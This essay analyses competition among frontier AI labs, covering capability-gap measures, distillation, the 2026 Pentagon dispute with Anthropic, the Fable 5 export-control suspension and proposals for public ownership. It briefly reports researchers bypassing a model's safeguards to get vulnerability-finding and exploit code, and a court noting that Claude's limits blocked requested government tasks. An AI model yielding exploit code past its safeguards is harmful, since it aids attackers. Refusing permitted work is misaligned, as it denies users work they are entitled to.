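# How nationalisation or international coordination would change competition among frontier AI labs

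## How frontier labs compete and how far apart they are

A frontier lab is a company or institute whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026, the clearest examples are three American companies: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind with Gemini 4. Two more American firms, xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse), follow them, as do several Chinese labs, mainly Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). All of them build large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text and are then trained further to work as assistants and agents.

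Governments have begun to intervene in this rivalry, and some proposals would have them go much further by merging labs or running a joint international project. The effect of any such step depends on how close the labs already are and what keeps them close.

The labs compete for customers, chips, researchers, capital and government contracts. Success in one area helps in the others, because revenue and outside investment pay for chips, chips determine how many experiments researchers can run, and researchers prefer employers with plenty of money and chips. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Price matters more as the models become harder to tell apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that scored two points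 below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much.

### Measuring the distance

The distance between two labs' best models is the capability gap. No single test can measure it for long, because models come to solve nearly every item on a benchmark, and labs report results on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, based the index on a statistical model like those that examiners use to score pupils who sat different papers. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* is

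score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties together puts two models on one scale even if nobody ran them on the same benchmark. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 fixes the units. These units come from the statistical model, so a step from 150 to 158 need not be the same gain in usefulness as a step from 130 to 138.

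On Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. A lead of *d* points implies that the higher-rated model wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Anthropic's best model would therefore win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's. In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which implies about 76%. That is a large convergence, or narrowing of the capability gap between labs, though some of it may be specific to the site. Stanford HAI cites 2025 work by Singh and colleagues suggesting that labs can raise their rank by adapting to Arena, for instance by testing model variants that are never made public.

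The third measure is lag in months. An analyst takes the follower's score and finds when the leader reached the same level. This measure is the easiest to grasp but also the most sensitive to how the analyst defines "the same level".

### Who leads, and by how much

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then through June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

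Those are changes in the leading model, and often one OpenAI model replaced another. In a later table of scores from Epoch AI, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had three leads of roughly six or seven months each, while Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. For most of that period one company was ahead by a small margin and its rivals occasionally overtook it, so the usual picture of labs overtaking one another every few weeks is somewhat exaggerated. Some changes in the lead are also statistical noise. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5 in one fit of the index and 0.8 points below it in another.

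The same table gives each lab's position among models released by 2 August 2026.

| Lab | Best model | ECI | Points behind | First rival model above that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
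| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 8.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |

The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the order of the last four rows is not meaningful. The table is also out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot have all released stronger models since.

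Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its score, which is close to the smallest lag on record. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 Arena points in March 2026, meaning that visitors preferred the American model about 56% of the time. Yet in early March the ECI gap was ten points, about as far as the frontier moves in eight or nine months. The two findings are compatible because people who ask everyday questions may not notice a difference that shows up in hard mathematics or long programming tasks.

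Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models is largely the same as the lag of Chinese models. From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It put the lag at four months under a lenient rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months.

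In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) repeated the exercise on 3 December 2026 with a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but a lag grows every day until the follower's next release. A lag measured in months therefore reflects release dates as much as differences between the labs.

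The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a longer lag for computer security than Epoch's general figure. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the labs cannot see. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models tune them harder to public benchmarks. If so, the headline figures understate the lag, and the private-benchmark figure is probably a better guide to how well the models handle unfamiliar work.

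### Points, months and hidden models

Lag is the gap in points divided by the pace of the frontier. A gap of 8 points is four months if the frontier advances 24 points a year, and 6.4 months if it advances 15. The slower pace is the realistic one. Epoch AI measured about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and its later analysis gives 14 a year since September 2024. The frontier has risen faster over short periods, such as at a rate of 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but no one has recorded a lasting pace of 24. Epoch's pairing of 8 points with four months does not imply such a pace, because the lenient rule shortens the lag. The stricter figure of six months agrees well with the measured pace.

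All these numbers describe released models, and labs keep stronger ones to themselves for reasons of safety, cost or competition. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a rare view of the company's unreleased models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that makes it an assistant. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own record two weeks earlier. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on general capability, according to a Chinese news account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's record also ends with an unreleased model from November.

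The public ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be wrong in either direction. Open-weight models are probably more than Raschka's three months behind closed ones, because although their makers may hold models back too, the closed labs have more to lose from an early release. Pretraining loss could in principle show the hidden part of these gaps, but it depends on the test text, so two labs' curves are comparable only if both use the same text. It also leaves out everything that later training adds.

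### Why the labs stay close

Four channels carry ability from leaders to followers, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is the movement of staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025, and in July 2026 the company released a model with an ECI of 150.2, the level GPT-5 had reached eleven months earlier. Meta's results before and after a hiring drive are more direct evidence. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind the frontier in April 2025. That summer Meta set up a new lab and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with exceptionally large pay offers. By April 2026 its first Muse model was 6 points behind. Meta also spent heavily on chips in those months, so hiring cannot explain all of the improvement, but roughly halving the gap within a year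 is what we would expect if much of a lab's advantage is what its employees know.

Labs used to learn about each other's methods mainly from published research, but they now publish less. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a recent example of how methods spread. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024 and kept the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored above OpenAI's first preview but below the full o1, and openly described its training method, in which the model produces groups of answers and learns from how each one scores against fixed rules. Google and Anthropic had reasoning models out by the end of February, too early to owe much to DeepSeek's paper. The useful information for rivals was that the approach worked, and OpenAI's secrecy about its method delayed them by a few months at most. Since then Stanford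 HAI has found that the most capable models are among the least transparent. Open-weight releases are only partly an exception. Mozilla looked at 16 notable ones and found that none came with full instructions for reproducing its training data.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, which lets it copy part of the leader's ability cheaply, without repeating much of the leader's trial and error. The technique clearly works. DeepSeek used some 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became far better at mathematics and programming. It is harder to establish how much frontier followers have gained from distilling their rivals' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs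 of DeepSeek distilling its models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. Both accusers have a commercial interest in making the claim. Followers' longer lag on private benchmarks fits the accusation, because a copied model should do best on the kinds of question its makers thought to ask, but tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern. Distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader but not past it, and it works only while the leader sells access to its best model.

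The last channel is a common supply of chips. Most labs buy from Nvidia, Anthropic rents chips designed by its competitor Google, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors. No American lab can therefore keep a better generation of hardware to itself for long, while Chinese labs buy under American export limits. The common supply probably explains less of the closeness between labs than it seems to, because even a large advantage in quantity has not produced a lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it marks both figures as speculative. If they are even roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power as OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and ended up three points behind.

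### Effective compute

The Grok comparison makes sense when computing power and know-how are considered together. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new method that reaches a given capability level with half the operations doubles effective compute without any new chips.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. On that estimate, a capability that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 a year from now. A follower with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the chips would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months, the time it takes for a sixfold annual gain to compound to tenfold. A lab using year-old methods would need six times the leader's chips to match it.

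Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 support the same conclusion. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this count includes the later stages of training, though a reply to the post notes that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, but concedes that it cannot see their data. Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding a better algorithm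 takes many experiments.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi used about one-eleventh of the computing power. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year account for a factor of about 2.3 over that time, which leaves a factor of nearly five. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks, unusually good engineering at Moonshot, an error in the speculative figure for GPT-5 or a combination of these could explain the rest. Whatever the explanation, a follower with far fewer chips came close to the frontier of half a year before. This makes things harder for governments, because they can count chips more easily than they can track algorithms, which spread through what people know.

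### Forms of control, and what they could change

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership of a lab, or the power to direct it as an owner would. In soft nationalisation, the lab stays private while the government gradually gains control through contracts, export rules, security demands and access rights. Neither necessarily reduces the number of competitors, since a state could own three labs and let them compete with each other.

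Consolidation means merging several labs' staff, computing power and models into fewer projects. A government can order it, but two private companies can also do it themselves. International coordination covers any arrangement between states about frontier AI, from an incident hotline to verified limits on training or a joint project.

These interventions can change the number of rivals, the pace of progress and the capability gap, and an effect on one is easily mistaken for an effect on another. Labs converge only when the gap shrinks. Suppose a leader scores 160, a follower scores 152, and each gains 14 points a year. The gap stays at 8 points, and the follower is just under seven months behind. If a government slows both labs to 7 points a year, the gap is still 8 points, so the labs have neither converged nor diverged. But the lag doubles to almost 14 months, which could be misread as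 a widening gap. If the government slows only the leader to 7 points a year and the follower still gains 14, the gap closes in about 14 months. The labs would then converge because the leader was delayed, with the follower improving no faster than before.

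## Control of one company: Washington and Anthropic in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government kept Anthropic's newest models off the market while its rivals' models stayed on sale. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a military contract. Ten days before the government blocked the models, President Trump had signed an order that gives it early access to new models if their makers agree. These events are the closest thing yet to a test of what happens when a state controls frontier labs one at a time.

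### Two restrictions in a military contract

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical way to enforce its terms there.

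On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put national-defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Hegseth added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". This was true and gave him his leverage, because several labs were so close in ability that the Pentagon could drop one and lose fairly little.

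Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Agencies did not wait for the formal designation, which was dated 3 March. The government's central purchasing and personnel offices cut off Claude at once, and the Treasury and Veterans Affairs followed within days.

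Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation, that it had demanded a role in approving military decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an active operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

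Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation made under a 2018 supply-chain law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

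On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The D.C. judges gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt than Lin, who had looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

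The two rulings are compatible in practice. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work. The much wider ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic no longer applies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

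### Early access by agreement

While the lawsuits continued, other parts of the government were starting to work more closely with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying it that same month.

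The White House then tried to settle how the government should get access to such models before release. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that it postponed a draft executive order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA administers classified benchmarks, and a lab may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). All of this is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless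 refers in its title to "mandatory implications", since the order sets up a permanent system for reviewing models before release.

A delay that applies equally to every American lab doesn't change the capability gap between them, but it does reduce their lead over labs outside the arrangement. At the frontier's recent pace, a full 30 days of progress is a little over one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If American labs held every release for that long, Chinese labs would be up to a month closer to the best public model without having improved at all. The reduction in the American lead is probably smaller, because labs can use those weeks for testing they would do anyway.

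### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received an export-control directive telling it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that it knows of no earlier American use of export-control powers of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

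The directive cited national security and gave no details. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted it. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the finding narrow and warning that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It added that government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds.

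After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had a better argument. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the exploit. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but outsiders can repeat most of them because the models are on sale or free to download. If the results are right, the directive did not keep this particular ability from anyone. Officials may have known something they could not publish. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* raises the possibility of classified evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but describes this as unlikely to have been the main reason for the directive.

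On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company's own list also includes early government access to models and safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for government research. Washington therefore got much of what the order of 2 June had only invited labs to offer. Fable 5 also came back slightly worse for ordinary users, because a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time interrupts more harmless programming work.

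In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The Pentagon's designation was still in force.

### What the rivals did

OpenAI moved first, announcing within hours of the break with Anthropic on 27 February that it had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety terms were "safety theater". More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's injunction came after four weeks, so nobody knows whether the estimate was sound.

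Employees of two competing labs, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Trade associations whose members feared similar treatment also filed in support.

That fear proved reasonable in June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners received access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving it "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The table compares the two companies' newest models.

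| Dates in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 on general sale | GPT-5.5 on general sale |
| 12 to about 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | GPT-5.5 on general sale |
| About 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | GPT-5.6 for about 20 approved partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Fable 5 on general sale | GPT-5.6 still limited |
| From 9 July | Fable 5 on general sale | GPT-5.6 on general sale |

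The best model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was unavailable for about two weeks, during which OpenAI sold a model it had already released. Anthropic then had Fable 5 on general sale for eight days while GPT-5.6 was not. The government thus took back much of whatever advantage the export controls had given OpenAI.

### Selling and leading

Almost all the effect of these interventions was on Anthropic's sales, not on its ability to build the best model. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and, for a time, the right to sell its newest products, but it kept its researchers, chips and models. Fable 5 came out a little over three months after Trump's ban and was still at the top of Epoch AI's ranking in August.

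The ban during the 18 days covered access to two finished models and did not halt Anthropic's research. Even a complete halt would have been hard to detect, because the frontier moves only about 0.7 points in 18 days and the margin of error on Fable 5's score is several times larger.

A longer ban could have slowed Anthropic's progress on capability through several effects that build up over months. Lost revenue would have meant fewer chips and, later, fewer experiments. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who could not legally use the company's best model in their work. Labs increasingly use their models to do research, so a year of that restriction might have done more damage than the lost sales. Staff might also have left for a lab where they could work freely.

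Capability also affects sales. In February Hegseth could point to other vendors, but by April Anthropic had a model that security agencies wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with the company while the Pentagon still called it a risk to national security. A lab with a clear lead in something the state needs is hard to exclude for long, but the state also has more reason to compel it to cooperate, which is the logic behind the Defense Production Act threat.

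### The ladder of soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke proposed the theory of soft nationalisation in 2024 as an alternative to the idea that Washington would one day merge the labs into a new Manhattan Project. They expected the government to adopt one measure after another as its security worries grew, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalisation. These measures include oversight of management, limits on customers and uses, staff vetting, security rules, and government shareholdings, which Trump himself floated in early June 2026. They thought outright seizure unlikely because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, frontier research is closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers believe in private competition. The government could usually get what it wants at a lower price by controlling the companies without owning them.

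One objection is that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a normal technology. A government that feared superintelligence would find a way past shareholders and lawsuits. The events of 2026 cannot settle this, because the government never showed that much fear. They do support the weaker claim that a state can exert considerable control over a company without owning it.

The Cairo Review arranges the same process as a ladder with three stages below seizure. The events fall on it as follows.

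| Stage | What the state gains | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Tests, reports and an early look at models | The order of 2 June; most of Anthropic's commitments of 30 June |
| Conditional permission | A say in who gets a model, and when | The export controls of 12 June; the limits on GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified work, priority access, directed capacity | The demand for "all lawful uses"; OpenAI's Pentagon deal; agencies' use of Mythos; the Defense Production Act threat |
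| Seizure | Ownership, or an owner's powers | None |

The supply-chain designation doesn't fit any of these stages, because each stage brings a lab closer to the state and the designation pushed Anthropic away. It makes more sense as a penalty for refusing the third stage. Washington also didn't go through the stages in order. It threatened compulsion in February, set up voluntary testing on 2 June and imposed a ban ten days later. A single law can also serve different stages. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act only to make labs report safety tests and large computing clusters.

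The ladder is therefore useful as a list of powers but a poor guide to the order and timing of their use. The Cairo Review's own remark that officials, labs and cloud companies "improvised a decision process in real time" is closer to what happened. Cheng and Katzke imagined a government choosing packages of measures to suit its security needs, yet in early March the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic while still negotiating a contract with it. The same official, Michael, wrote the memorandum of 2 March that justified the designation and told Amodei by email on 4 March, the day after the designation became formal, that they were "very close".

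The line between voluntary and compulsory review also became less clear. A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After June, any lab that declined a voluntary review knew the government might resort to compulsion.

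### Does selective control reorder the rivals?

A common view is that controlling one lab changes who is ahead but leaves competition as fierce as before. Who was ahead did change in government contracting, where OpenAI gained at the Pentagon as Anthropic lost. The number of frontier labs stayed the same, and no change in capability could be traced to Washington.

Selective control soon extended to both companies, and from about 26 June to the end of the month neither could sell its newest model freely. Some of the competition also shifted from winning customers to winning over officials. Anthropic now offers the government staff and computing power, which a rich lab can spare but a new entrant may not be able to. If a smooth launch comes to depend on such offers, the number of serious rivals could fall over several years without anyone ordering a merger. Hegseth's January policy also requires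 the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract, so no lab can bid for defence work with stricter limits than its rivals.

A report from Amazon, which develops its own models, set off the ban. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud, so it had little to gain from taking Claude offline. But every lab has now seen that reporting a flaw in a competitor's model to the government can get that model removed from the market.

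### Do foreign users leave for Chinese models?

The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's discretion makes open-weight models more attractive, especially Chinese ones. The mechanism is plausible. A foreign company that depends on Claude cannot protect itself by moving to OpenAI, because the same government can restrict both, as it did within a fortnight. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded, and the best open-weight models in June 2026 were Chinese.

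That does not mean many users left. On 12 June a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening. In the months before, the best open-weight model had been about 8 points behind the best closed one. One 18-day suspension a year would make a model unavailable 5% of the time. That is a good reason to keep a substitute ready, but a weak reason to use an inferior model the rest of the time. I expect Chinese models to gain users first as backups.

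Comparing foreign customers' usage data with American customers' could test this. Both groups lost Fable 5 and both could adopt the much stronger Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, but only the foreign customers had reason to fear another ban based on nationality. If their use of Chinese models grew faster than Americans' in the months after 12 June, the ban would be a likely cause. A rise in Chinese models' overall share would prove little, because Kimi K3's release could also explain it.

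Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended. Hardly anyone had built a product on it, and few companies can change suppliers in under three weeks. Suspending a model that foreign businesses had relied on for a year would test their loyalty, and Anthropic's position among its rivals, much more severely.

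## Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 the US government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it decided who could buy their newest models. Meanwhile, politicians, commentators and OpenAI were proposing that the public own part or all of the labs. Unlike contracts and export controls, ownership would give the government a financial interest in how hard the labs compete with one another.

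### From a donated 5% to confiscation

On 5 June President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest more to an eye for profit than to populism.

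OpenAI's Sam Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would hold shares in AI companies and pass the returns on to citizens. OpenAI would donate its shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. By July Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company hand over 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up shares, although it had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

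The effect of government shares on competition depends heavily on whether the state holds them in every lab. A state that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would profit whenever OpenAI took Anthropic's customers. A state that owned 5% of both would care less about who won, and would do best financially if neither cut its prices.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill of 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would vote the shares. It would have to promote "fair competition" along with worker welfare, public safety, the environment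 and financial solvency, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

The bill would give companies with other lines of business 90 days to split them off, so Google DeepMind would lose its tie to the advertising business that helps pay for its research. A young company would owe half its stock within 90 days of reaching the sales threshold, which would probably make investors warier of backing a challenger. Roll Call (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

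Sanders told reporters that the public could not lose money even if the labs never made a profit, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Fortune, 2026). The public would pay nothing for the shares, but the fund would still have to pay out 5% of its value every year. If the labs paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares or press the labs to earn more, for instance by charging higher prices.

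In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two labs if they fail. They point out that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much alike, while open-weight models follow close behind. Competition between such similar models could therefore lead to nationalisation by eliminating the profits that keep the labs private. Under their proposal, the government would run the labs' research as national laboratories and their data centres as utilities. The labs would cooperate instead of conducting "perpetually dueling training runs", and officials would ration computing power according to public benefit.

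Frontier development in those two labs would presumably slow. Google, Meta and xAI would continue, and they could hire any researchers who refused a civil-service salary, a loss the two authors accept. Meta recovered quickly after its hiring drive, which suggests that public labs could fall behind as quickly if they lost their best researchers. As of early December 2026, neither of the two labs had collapsed.

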